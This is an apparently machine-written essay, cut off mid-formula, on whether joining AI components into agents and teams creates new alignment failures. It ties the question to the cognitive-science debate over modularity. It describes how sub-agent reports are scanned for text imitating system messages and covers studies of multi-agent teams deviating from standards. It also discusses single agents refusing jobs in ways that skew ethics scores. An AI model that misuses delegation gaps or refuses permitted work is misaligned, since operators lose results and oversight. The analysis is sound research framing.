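# Does joining specialised AI components create new alignment failures?

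## Composite AI systems and what would count as a new failure

A composite AI system is a set of components joined by ordinary software to act together for one operator or user. At least one component is a large language model. The rest may be tools (a web search, a program that runs code), a store of notes, more copies of the model that work on parts of the task, or a checker that inspects the result. Every AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, has this form to some degree. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), defines such an agent as a model plus the code wrapped around it.

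Developers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, then test them with a single agent talking to a single user. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, point out that this does not show whether the models still behave well when several agents work together. The wider question is whether a joined system fails in ways that the same model does not when it works alone.

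### One request, followed through a coding agent

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, is a good example because Anthropic documents in detail how it is built. Suppose a user asks it to give a web shop a page where customers can download their order history. The project's notes file contains a rule against writing customers' e-mail addresses to a log.

The scaffold is the ordinary software that calls the model, runs its tools, stores its memory and passes messages. Before the model produces an output, the scaffold assembles its context, which is the text the model will work from. The context includes stored instructions that the user wrote and notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions after the user corrected it. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". The model usually follows them, but the software does not force it to. To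 block an action for certain, a user has to write a hook, a small script that the scaffold runs before a tool call.

The model then calls a tool by producing text in an agreed format, for instance to open a file. The scaffold checks the call against its permission rules, runs the tool and adds the output to the context. Each place where one component's output becomes another's input is an interface, and the request has already crossed several.

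The main model can act as a coordinator, handing side questions to sub-agents, which are other instances of a model with their own contexts. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives typical questions, such as how an existing service handles log-ins or where a shared helper function lives. According to Anthropic, an ordinary sub-agent starts without the conversation so far or the files the coordinator has read, and works from a task message that the coordinator writes. Most sub-agents also receive the user's notes file, but the built-in ones for searching code and for planning skip it to keep research fast and cheap. No ordinary sub-agent receives the notes that the main model wrote for itself. (The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation.) Cognitive scientists would call an ordinary sub-agent informationally encapsulated, since it cannot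 use information held elsewhere in the system.

Anthropic accepts the gap because the coordinator still has the notes when it reads the sub-agent's report, so the sub-agent does not need most of the rules. If it does need one, the user has to restate it in the request. When the sub-agent returns its report, the scaffold scans it for text that imitates the scaffold's own system messages and adds a header stating that any instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The scan does not check whether the content is malicious. The coordinator then reads the report, writes the code, runs the tests and tells the user that the page is ready.

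### Three degrees of integration

A bare model takes in text and returns text. A model with tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again is a single agent. Several agents that exchange messages or share files make a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single agents from teams by the number of "reasoning loci". A single-agent system has one model instance in control of one sequential loop, however many tools it uses and however often it reviews its own work. Teams differ in how their members are connected. The members may work in isolation while an aggregator joins their outputs, answer to a coordinator, talk to each other directly, or combine a coordinator with direct communication.

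The lone coder in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues could write files and run commands, so it was already a composite system. Calling such an agent "monolithic", as people sometimes do, is misleading. Comparing it with a team measures what dividing the work adds. Failures that enter through a tool can affect both, so this comparison doesn't isolate them. Measuring what tools and memory add would require comparing the single agent with a bare model, which is impossible for many tasks because a bare model cannot take actions such as deleting a file.

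The line between one agent and several is also partly a design choice. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to compile a team of agents into one agent with a library of skills, which are instructions that the agent selects when it needs them. The compiled version performed nearly as well as the team while using far fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Two products that behave the same may therefore be classed differently, one as a single agent and the other as several. Claims about ability raise a similar problem, according to Van Duijn and colleagues, because a scaffold that adds memory or a verification step may give the system an ability that the bare model lacks. Anyone who makes such a claim therefore has to say whether it concerns the model or the system.

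Single agents with tools are now ordinary business software. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, August 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents overall were scaling coding agents. These figures cover agents of any design, so they don't show how many organisations use teams of agents. Product defaults are better evidence of how common teams are. Claude Code delegates to its built-in sub-agents without the user asking, lets up to 20 run at once, and allows sub-agents to start their own, three layers deep. Teams in which several instances share a task list and message each other directly are less established. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, as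 it stood in April 2026, labels this feature experimental and off by default. For jobs too big for a handful of sub-agents, Anthropic also offers scripts that run many of them and check their results against each other. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) anticipates teams of thousands, and acknowledges that aligning each agent does not guarantee that the team behaves as intended.

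### Alignment of a part and of the whole

A component is aligned when it meets its own specification. A file reader must return the file, and a memory store must return what somebody stored in it. A sub-agent's specification is its role, its task message and the standards of conduct that the model's developer trained into it. The whole system is aligned when its result does what the operator intends and meets those standards.

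Researchers have used different standards to measure misalignment in these systems. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count any deviation from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models as misalignment. They treat the constitution as a minimum standard and make no claim about ethics more broadly. Srinivasan and colleagues instead compare a team's choices with those the same model makes when it handles the whole task alone, on the grounds that the lone model weighs the options as an informed and aligned decision-maker would. This relative measure is convenient when a task forces a trade-off with no agreed right answer, but a team that chooses badly still passes if the lone agent chooses equally badly.

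Both definitions depend on a single operator or user whose intentions set the standard. Markets of agents with different owners have no such person. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each serve their owner faithfully and still produce a result that neither owner wants, and there is no shared specification by which to judge the whole system misaligned. The single-agent baseline is also unavailable, because one agent cannot loyally represent both sides, and no single party can redesign all the components after a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues (2025) that lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the ways multi-agent systems fail. In a team with one operator and one shared goal, miscoordination is the failure to suspect first. Rival owners have motives for conflict from the start, and their agents may also collude at the expense of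 third parties. Shen and colleagues leave competing agents out of their study because cooperative systems are more common in practice.

### Telling a new failure from an old one

In the web shop example, suppose the shared helper for exporting data writes every record it handles to a debug log. The search sub-agent correctly found the helper and explained how to call it, but had never seen the rule about e-mail addresses. The coordinator knew the rule but saw no sign of a conflict in the sub-agent's short report. The tests passed, and customers' e-mail addresses are now in a log file.

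We can sort failures like this one into three kinds by asking whether any component breached its own specification, and how often the same model produces the same harm when given the whole task and all the information (the single-agent baseline).

- A failure carried over unchanged: some component breached its specification, and the baseline does the same about as often and as badly. A model that invents a software library when working alone will also invent one inside a team.
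- A failure that integration makes more frequent or more severe: the baseline shows it too, but less often or in a milder form.
- A composition failure: the whole system produced a harmful outcome although every component met its own specification. The leaked addresses are an example, provided that a lone agent would have read the helper's code with the rule in its context and noticed the problem.

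Kim and colleagues' error amplification factor, which is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, can measure failures that integration makes more frequent. On a financial analysis benchmark, their single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and their coordinated teams 63.1%, so the factor is 0.369/0.651, or about 0.57, meaning the teams made fewer errors. On a planning game, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams of isolated agents 17.0%, so the factor is 0.830/0.432, or about 1.9. These errors are failures to finish a task, but the same ratio works for harmful outcomes if they are counted.

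The ratio is undefined when the baseline never fails, which is when a failure looks new. With few runs, a baseline can also appear never to fail when it sometimes does. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times on one of their main tasks. If a harm appears in none of 30 baseline runs, its true rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence. So a harm seen only in the team may also occur in the baseline, but less often. The check on specifications is more informative in such cases, since an investigator can apply it to a single transcript.

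That check has its own weakness, because the result depends on how broadly the specifications are written. If every sub-agent's instructions include "make sure the finished product is safe", any harm breaches somebody's specification and so none counts as a composition failure, while with narrow enough instructions nearly every harm does. The category is only useful if investigators use the specifications in force when the system ran, as given in its role prompts, task messages and tool descriptions, rather than writing their own afterwards.

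### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Shen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that "alignment does not compose by default". Such a result may reflect other differences between the team and the lone agent rather than composition, so the comparison should keep the model, task, information and compute the same.

Shen's and Srinivasan's groups both held the model fixed, which is easy in a laboratory. Deployed systems often mix models. Claude Code, for example, lets users route sub-agents to cheaper models, so a failure there may come from a weaker model rather than from the division of labour. Both systems being compared should also get the task in the same words and with the same tools, as in Kim's study.

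The team as a whole should receive the same information as the single agent, but no member needs to hold all of it, because the experiment partly tests the effect of splitting it. By the data processing inequality, a message cannot contain more information about the answer than its sender's evidence did. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses this inequality to derive that discussion among agents adds no information when they all have the same prompt and no outside source of feedback. Discussion can still help by applying more computation to the information the agents already have.

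Compute is where comparisons most often go wrong. A team makes many model calls where a single agent may make one, and extra calls improve answers without any teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tracks six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. For a debate in which K agents speak for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, he works out how many independent answers from one agent would use the same number of tokens:

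k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model generates rather than receives as input. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 20. Comparing that debate with one answer from one agent is a poor test of debate.

Many published advantages of teams over a single model disappear when the single model is given more compute. In a set of 14 model and benchmark pairs that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy and a five-agent debate 71.5%, but a simple majority vote over the debaters' opening answers, given before they read one another's, scored 74.7%. Across nine studies, 123 comparisons showed a team beating one pass by a single model, and in 53 of them the lead disappeared once the single model could draw several samples. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly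 reports that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts when both had equal budgets of reasoning tokens.

All of that concerns accuracy, and only part of it carries over to alignment. Extra compute cannot lower the best accuracy a single agent could reach, so an experimenter can safely argue from a single-agent baseline that had less compute. But extra compute could raise or lower an alignment score, because more thinking might lead an agent to notice a hazard or to find a more profitable plan that ignores it. Alignment comparisons should therefore use matched budgets, and experimenters have to choose what to match. Kim's group equalised the total number of steps, which left each team member with fewer than the lone agent had. Some of the harm they attribute to coordination may be what happens to any agent with too few steps.

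The four controls do not remove every confound. Role prompts may affect behaviour on their own, since a model told that it is a cost analyst may simply act like one. Shen and colleagues therefore gave the single agent in their consulting tasks the same list of roles and asked it to simulate the discussion. In their software tasks, they allowed the single coder extra iterations so that it would not do worse merely because it had fewer attempts. An intervention that tells a team to care about safety may also work because of that instruction alone. Srinivasan's group therefore ran a second baseline, a single agent with two added sentences about its responsibility for safety, and judged teams against the range between the two baselines.

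Refusals also distort the scores, because a single agent that declines the job earns a perfect ethics score while producing nothing. Single agents declined more often than teams. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal from their consulting results for one Claude model, the single agent's lead shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Refusals thus explained about 22% of the gap, and the rest appeared in proposals that both sides had written.

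## The debate over massive modularity and central cognition

In the web shop example, the search sub-agent was informationally encapsulated, because it could not use a rule that another part of the system held. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this idea central to cognitive science in 1983. He argued that perception and language run on modules, which are specialised, encapsulated mechanisms, but that reasoning and decision-making do not. Evolutionary psychologists replied that specialised mechanisms do the reasoning and deciding too, a view known as massive modularity. The survey *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) describes a third camp, which holds that newborns have little more than perception and a general ability to learn. The argument between the first two camps is the useful one for anyone who builds systems from specialised parts, because each side had to work out what a collection of such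 parts cannot do and what could make up for it.

### Fodor's modules

Fodor gave modules nine typical features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains roughly as follows:

- Domain specificity: the mechanism handles a narrow range of inputs, such as colours, faces or the grammar of sentences.
- Mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to. English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
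- Limited central accessibility: the rest of the mind receives its output but not the steps that led there.
- Speed: it finishes in half a second or less. People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by only about a quarter of a second.
- Informational encapsulation: it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind.
- Shallow outputs: it delivers everyday categories such as "dog", not theoretical ones such as "proton".
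- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own brain circuits.
- Characteristic breakdowns: brain damage can destroy face recognition, for example, and spare most other abilities.
- Characteristic development: it matures on much the same schedule in every child. Single words come at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) treats modularity as a matter of degree, so a module need not have all nine marks. He applies the word to any system that is modular "to some interesting extent", and suggests that encapsulation is perhaps the most important mark.

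The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed ones, and the second looks longer. Someone who measures both lines knows that they are equal but still sees them as unequal, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

Encapsulation restricts what a mechanism can consult while it works, not what it accepts as input. The anthropologist Dan Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001) separates a device's inputs from its database. A device that recognises words takes speech sounds as input and has a mental dictionary as its database. If it can consult only the dictionary, it is encapsulated, however many different sounds it accepts. Encapsulation also helps explain some of the other marks. A mechanism with little to search through can be fast, and one that cannot consult the person's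 goals will run even when the person would prefer it not to.

Critics doubt that even perception is this closed. In the double flash illusion, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, so sound seems to affect what they see. Other evidence now looks weaker. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, which suggested that effort changes vision. But the effect disappeared when a later experiment asked participants to report only how far away the target looked, so effort had probably changed their judgement rather than their sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the case against encapsulated vision is weaker than its supporters claim.

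### Why Fodor thought the centre could not be modular

Central cognition takes what perception delivers and settles what to believe and do. Fodor thought that belief has two properties that rule out encapsulation.

He called the first "isotropic", meaning that any fact may bear on any belief. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny gave an example in 1999, in which Max's accomplice says he drew money from their London bank that day. Max might doubt him because it is a public holiday in London, because the whole city had a power cut, or because somebody saw the accomplice in New York at lunchtime. Nobody could list in advance all the facts that might expose the lie, so a lie detector with a fixed database would miss some of them.

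The second property is "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well the evidence supports a belief depends on how the belief fits with everything else the person believes. Suppose someone's wallet goes missing after a dinner party. A hole in their coat pocket would explain the loss, and so would theft by a friend. Most people would check the pocket first, because accepting the theft would mean revising many other beliefs about the friend. A system with access to only some of a person's beliefs cannot judge how much revision a new belief would require.

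Forming beliefs therefore requires access to potentially everything the person knows. An encapsulated system lacks that access, so the systems that form beliefs are not modular. Fodor found this conclusion depressing because he thought cognitive science had made almost no progress on anything but modules. Modules are easy to study because they behave in isolation much as they do within the whole mind.

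Fodor's main evidence came from the history of science, where a fact of botany might in principle settle a question in astronomy. In *Moderately Massive Modularity* (2003), the philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that science is a poor model of individual thought. Scientists work in groups over years and keep written records, whereas a person deciding whether to believe a remark has a few seconds and no notes. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same objection in *So How Does the Mind Work* (2005).

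Carruthers also has an answer to the case of Max. A module for understanding other minds could hold the general rule that people know whether they have done something memorable today. Given the accomplice's statement, it would infer that he is lying if he did not withdraw the money. Other systems would then check whether he did, and one of them would supply the information that the banks were closed. The module would take this as a new input and conclude that the accomplice lied. It could therefore accept information on any subject, even though its own database contains only a few rules about minds.

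This preserves the module but leaves part of Fodor's problem, because something still had to connect bank holidays with the accomplice's honesty. Carruthers accepts that the exchange needs some direction. He suggests either a general-purpose executive, which would mean conceding Fodor's point, or a "virtual executive" that emerges from simple rules about which information is salient and relevant.

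Fodor's argument requires only that central processes draw on information too widely for a fixed, private database to suffice. That is hard to deny, even though everyday thought is surely less thorough than science. His conclusion is still limited to encapsulation, so many specialised mechanisms might carry out reasoning, provided they can consult one another's information.

### The case for massive modularity

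The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby built the evolutionary case for massive modularity, which Villena (2023) sets out in three steps in *Massive Modularity*. When two problems need different solutions, one general solution will do worse than two specialised ones. Our ancestors faced many such problems, including finding food, choosing mates and spotting cheats. Natural selection should therefore have produced many specialised mechanisms.

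Carruthers adds an analogy with the body in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* (2004). No animal has one organ that does the work of both heart and liver, or a single sense organ for light, sound and taste. Evolution usually adds a special-purpose part to what already exists, often by reusing old components untidily, and he sees no reason why minds should be different.

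These arguments make specialisation plausible but don't show that the whole mind is specialised. Villena points out that they compare many specialised mechanisms with a single general-purpose one, when evolution may have had other options. One alternative is a small number of general mechanisms that draw on a library of specialised knowledge. Natural selection also favours a design that outperforms the rivals available at the time, even if a better one is possible. Finally, the number of specialised mechanisms the argument predicts depends on how one counts problems, since choosing a mate could count as one problem or twenty.

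The other main argument for massive modularity assumes that the mind is a computer, so its processes must finish with the time and memory that a brain has. A process that had to consider everything the person believes could not do so. Even 100 beliefs have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of true and false, too many to check for consistency by brute force. Carruthers concludes that mental processes, including central thought, must be restricted in what they consult, and so must be modular. Fodor agrees that unrestricted processes are intractable, but he infers that present computational theories cannot explain central thought.

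The argument is weakest where it moves from "restricted" to "modular". A tractable process must avoid using all the information there is, but it need not be barred from any particular item. A reader with a good catalogue can find one book in a library of millions without opening the others, even though every book is available to her. Carruthers later responded to this objection by weakening encapsulation to a wide-scope form, in which a system may draw on outside information, but not on all of it during any one task. This makes his argument more defensible, but the wider notion also fits many systems that Fodor would have called unencapsulated.

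The experimental evidence is mixed. In one reasoning test, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken a rule. When the rule was that employees receive a pension after a set number of years, participants in the role of employees looked for employers who had withheld a pension, while those in the role of employers looked for employees who had received one they hadn't earned. A general-purpose reasoning system should have made the same choices in both roles, because the rule was the same. Defenders of massive modularity take the result as evidence of a specialised system for detecting cheats.

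If a specialised module handled reasoning about social exchange, brain damage should be able to remove that ability alone. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reason badly about social exchange have other social impairments too. People who do well at one kind of high-level thinking also tend to do well at others. A general mechanism that served them all would produce this pattern, but so could specialised mechanisms that share components.

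Villena concludes that massive modularity works better as a method for generating hypotheses than as a claim about what the mind is. A researcher picks a problem that our ancestors faced, proposes a mechanism for solving it and derives a surprising prediction. A successful prediction supports that one mechanism, but it does not show that the whole mind is made of such mechanisms.

### How weak can "module" become?

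Defenders of massive modularity use a broader definition of "module" than Fodor's when they claim that reasoning consists of modules. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), define a module as a mechanism that evolution has specialised for some function and that accepts inputs of a definable form. It need not be fast, automatic or encapsulated. They borrow the example of an internet search engine, which can look at the whole web but processes what it finds in one specialised way. On their view, a mechanism can be called encapsulated only with respect to a given kind of information.

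Fodor complained that a notion this loose makes a module of anything that gets its own box in a psychologist's flow chart. For example, Barrett and Kurzban call *modus ponens*, the rule that takes "p" and "if p then q" and delivers "q", domain specific because it accepts only if–then statements. Yet people can apply the rule to numbers, food or politics, so it looks as general as any mental operation could be. If this rule is specialised, it is hard to think of a mechanism that is not, and Villena likewise concludes that the weak definition probably makes every cognitive mechanism a module.

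Woodward and Cowie, whose chapter opposes Carruthers's 2004 essay in the same volume, argue that evolutionary psychologists must mean more than this. Everyone agrees that the mind has components that work on different principles. Massive modularity becomes controversial when it adds that the components are encapsulated and can evolve independently, and Woodward and Cowie dispute both additions. Independent evolution is doubtful in many cases. For instance, the number of lungs in an animal depends on the genes that make its body symmetrical, so selection cannot change one without disturbing the other.

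Barrett and Kurzban answer that their notion is not empty, because every specific proposal says which inputs a mechanism uses. If a proposed input makes no difference to the output, the proposal is wrong. This is a fair defence of the individual proposals, but it does little to support the general thesis that the whole mind is modular, since researchers can always replace a failed proposal with another. Barrett and Kurzban come close to conceding this when they say that it is not useful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular, and that researchers should ask what it computes and from what.

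In 2022 David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued that the dispute rests on a confusion, because one side uses "modularity" to mean specialisation and the other to mean encapsulation. Egeland replied in 2024 that many researchers on both sides care about domain specificity, so they do have something to disagree about. Specialisation and encapsulation both matter for composite AI systems. But every component in such a system is specialised because somebody gave it a job, so it is more useful to know which information each component cannot reach.

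### Getting an input to the right module

Fodor had another argument, which does not depend on the definition of encapsulation. Suppose that the mind has one module for triangles and another for squares. Some mechanism must send each shape to the correct module, so it has to examine both triangles and squares, which makes it less specialised than either module. If that mechanism is also a module within a larger set, a still more general one must send it its inputs. The regress ends in a mechanism that handles every kind of input, and massive modularity denies that such a mechanism exists.

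Barrett's solution is modelled on enzymes, which float among thousands of kinds of molecule, each binding only to those that fit its shape. Nothing has to direct the molecules to the right enzyme. In the same way, perceptual systems could place their outputs in a common pool from which each specialised system picks up whatever matches its template. Eyes and ears already work like this, since light and sound reach both organs but each responds to only one.

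This resolves the regress, but it works best when the right inputs have a recognisable form, and many do not. In his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor raised this objection to the proposed cheat detector. A situation must be identified as a social exchange before the detector can be applied to it, but social exchanges have no shape or colour in common. Recognising one may take a good deal of general understanding, in which case the hardest processing would happen before the module started.

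Templates also leave open what happens when several modules match the same input. Sperber suggests that the modules compete for limited processing resources. For example, a man who wakes up to a wet street would normally infer that it has rained, but today is the first of the month, when the city washes the street. If he already has the date in mind, the rule about street washing becomes more salient and receives the resources, so the inference about rain never runs, and no supervisor has to compare the two explanations. The same mechanism explains how he could go wrong, since he would have concluded that it had rained if he had not thought of the date.

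Routing does not strictly require a general-purpose reasoner. Template matching and competition can route inputs with little computation, but they make errors wherever form or salience is a poor guide to relevance.

### Language as the integrator

After specialists process their inputs, their results must still be combined. People can think about horses and tax law in a single thought, and a mechanism that joins two domains cannot belong to only one of them. Carruthers proposes that language joins domains. Nearly everyone in the debate, including Fodor, accepts that language is a module. It must also be able to receive conclusions from many other modules, since people can talk about all of those conclusions.

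In his account, one module concludes that a toy is in the corner with a long wall on its left, and another concludes that it is in the corner near the red wall. The language system turns each conclusion into a sentence, and grammar allows it to embed one in the other, giving "the toy is in the corner with the long wall on its left, near the red wall". The person can then say this sentence silently. Because the language system also understands speech, it interprets the silent sentence and passes the content to the other modules, and the cycle can repeat.

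The example comes from experiments on how animals and people orient themselves. In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, disoriented them and let them search. A rectangle has two diagonally opposite corners with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. The rats searched both equally often, even when they could have used a strong scent or a pattern on one wall to identify the correct one. They could use such cues in other circumstances, so they had the information but failed to combine it with the shape of the box.

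Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke repeated the task with people in the 1990s. Like the rats, children under six or seven ignored a brightly coloured wall, but adults used it. In a later study, adults who had to repeat a stream of speech during the task could no longer use the wall and relied on the shape of the room, while adults who had to copy a complex rhythm could still use it. The researchers concluded that the speech task had occupied the language system, and that language normally connects the two kinds of information.

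Later experiments weakened this conclusion. The original room measured about four feet by six. Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe (2002), in *Children's Use of Landmarks*, found that young children did use the coloured wall in a room with sides twice as long. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is Language Necessary for Human Spatial Reorientation?*, retested adults. Repeating speech interfered only when nobody had told the participants what the task would be, and a spatial task without words interfered at least as much. Neither had any effect in a larger room. Monkeys and some fish, which have no language, also combine shape with landmarks. Language may help people combine information, but these results show that it isn't the only way, and the rats' failure may depend on the setting as much as on how their minds are built.

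Carruthers lists three problems that his proposal leaves open: how people reason with the combined thoughts, how they invent new thoughts that no module supplied, and how they weigh every kind of consideration when deciding what to do. He calls these problems hard, but hopes that existing modules with small additions can do all of this.

### A workspace that broadcasts

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a different integrator in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). In his global workspace theory, many specialised processes run at once and compete for a small shared space. The winner's content goes out to all the others. Each process responds if the content matches information it holds, and the responses compete in the next round. Barrett's pool of outputs resembles this workspace, but the pool can hold many items for whichever system fits them, while the workspace sends very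 little at a time to every process.

In *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005), Murray Shanahan and Baars argue that this design answers Fodor's objection. No process has to search everything the person knows, because all the specialists check the broadcast against their own knowledge in parallel. When "he went to the bank today" reaches every process in Max's mind, the calendar process can supply the fact that today is a holiday. That fact may win the next round, and the process for reasoning about other people can then infer that the accomplice lied.

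The workspace allows any fact to bear on any belief, which is what Fodor meant by isotropic, but it does not guarantee that the right fact will be broadcast. Some process has to detect, from its own narrow knowledge, that it has something to contribute, and its contribution has to be selected over the others. Two facts that matter only in combination may each seem too unimportant to be selected. The Quinean property, that a belief is judged by how well it fits the whole body of belief, is harder still to achieve. Broadcasting one item to every specialist does not measure that fit, since no specialist has access to the whole. A workspace therefore approximates central cognition better in finding relevant facts than in judging overall plausibility.

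### Four predictions for systems of specialised parts

Four predictions follow from this literature for any system built from specialised parts, whether or not it is a mind. They are inferences, and no work in the literature states them in this general form.

Some inputs will go to the wrong module. Sperber distinguishes the inputs that a module evolved to handle from those that it accepts in practice. A face-recognition module accepts anything with the right arrangement of features, including things that are not faces. Barrett and Kurzban describe experiments in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, although they knew it was fudge. The disgust system responded to the shape, as it should, but the result was a mistake. Misrouting should therefore be most common for inputs that look like one kind of thing but are another. This prediction would be wrong if errors were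 no more frequent for misleading inputs than for ordinary ones. A central dispatcher would not remove the problem, but the errors would depend on how well it classifies inputs.

The system will miss considerations that cross domains, even when its parts together have all the information it needs. Cheng's rats knew the shape of the box and could detect the scent, but still searched the wrong corner half the time. The loss should be greatest when two relevant facts sit in different parts and neither looks important by itself. To test this, an experimenter can give one part all the facts and see whether the error disappears. If it persists, the problem is the reasoning rather than the division into parts. The larger-room experiments are a reason not to expect total failure, since whether the system combines the facts may depend on details of the task.

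Parts will conflict, and the system may have no common way to settle the conflict. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines can believe they are equal in length and still see them as unequal. When the system has to act, it may follow the strongest or most salient consideration instead of the best one. Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich noted that people would eat feces-shaped fudge for a small payment. Barrett and Kurzban replied that people wouldn't need to be paid if they weren't still disgusted. The money outweighed the disgust without correcting it. Carruthers sketches a simple decision module that similarly takes whichever desire is currently strongest and looks for a way to satisfy it. In a system like this, making one consideration more prominent should change the decision even when the evidence stays the same. A system with a shared standard for comparing considerations should be harder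 to sway.

Limited central accessibility implies that the centre will be unable to report accurately how a part reached its output. For example, someone who understands a sentence knows its meaning but not the steps by which the brain analysed it. A centre without access to the part's steps could report that it has no explanation, so predicting inaccurate reports requires the further assumption that it will make one up from other information it has. People often do this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason and, when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered.

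But specialisation alone does not make a part opaque. Carruthers argues that modules would evolve to hide their workings, because otherwise any change to one would force changes in every system that relied on its details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a monitoring mechanism might work the same way whatever those details were. The fourth prediction therefore applies to systems in which the centre receives only results. If the parts also keep a faithful record of their steps, and the centre consults it, the centre's reports could be accurate.

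## Which parts of an AI system behave like mental modules

Fodor devised his marks of a module to describe perception and language, and they fit some components of an AI agent much better than others. This matters because the four predictions about systems of specialised parts apply only where the parts are closed off in the way modules are. The table compares four common components on the marks most relevant to those predictions.

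| Component | Specialised? | What it can consult | Does it run unbidden? | What the rest of the system receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code tool | A calculator is; a code tool runs any program | The call, plus any files it has permission to open | No, it waits for a call | The result |
| Retrieval store | Narrow job, any subject | The query and its own documents | In some scaffolds, before every reply | Passages, without the reasons for their ranking |
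| Sub-agent | Usually not | Its instructions, its task message, what its tools return, and its training | No, the coordinator starts it | Usually a short report |
| Core language model | No | Everything in its context, and its training | Yes, it produces an output for any context | The text it writes, not its internal computation |

The calculator is the closest match to a mental module. It does one job quickly and uses only the numbers in the call. If a user tells the model that prices exclude tax, the calculator will still add up the untaxed prices unless the model includes the tax in the call.

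A retrieval store searches a collection of documents and returns the passages that best match a query. It meets Sperber's test for encapsulation, since the query is its input and the documents are its database. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) object in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* that the passages enter the context as fixed text, so an early estimate of a delivery delay and a later update can both appear there unreconciled. The store does not reconcile them, but a model with both passages in its context can compare them and search again.

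A code tool is harder to classify, because it can run a program about anything. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) likens people's understanding of other minds to memo, a small programming language built around words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". Memo contains nothing about walls, so a programmer modelling somebody walking through a maze has to write the walls into the program. A closed system can therefore reason about any subject if somebody supplies the facts, which is close to Carruthers's answer to the case of Max. When a language model writes a program for a code tool, the model likewise has to supply the relevant facts, and the tool cannot detect an omission.

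### Encapsulated context, general competence

A sub-agent is about as closed off as a retrieval store, but it is usually not specialised, because it is often the same general model as its coordinator. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) calls a team homogeneous when its agents share one base model and differ only in their prompts, tools and positions in the workflow. A single instance can simulate such a team by taking each role in turn in one long conversation. The coordinator and the sub-agent therefore differ mostly in the text in their contexts. In Fodor's terms, the sub-agent is a second copy of the central system, without most of the information available to the first.

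This makes its encapsulation much easier to undo than a mental module's. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists even when the viewer knows how long the lines are. In the web shop example, one sentence in the task message would have given the search sub-agent the rule about e-mail addresses, which it was already able to apply. But it is hard to know in advance which sentence to add.

Copies of one model tend to share mistakes as well as competence, so they can miss errors that a module with a different design might catch. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

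When all the sub-agents in a team run the same model, giving a task to the wrong one should do little harm, since any of them could do it with the right tools. The greater risk is that they miss connections between facts. If the team mixes models, its sub-agents differ in competence as well as context, so misrouting becomes a problem.

### Modular organisation inside one model

The core model looks undivided from the outside. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for divisions inside six models by giving them 46 tasks. The tasks came from four domains that they link to different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

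Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron i in the model's feed-forward layers, the researchers calculated a score:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on the original problem − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

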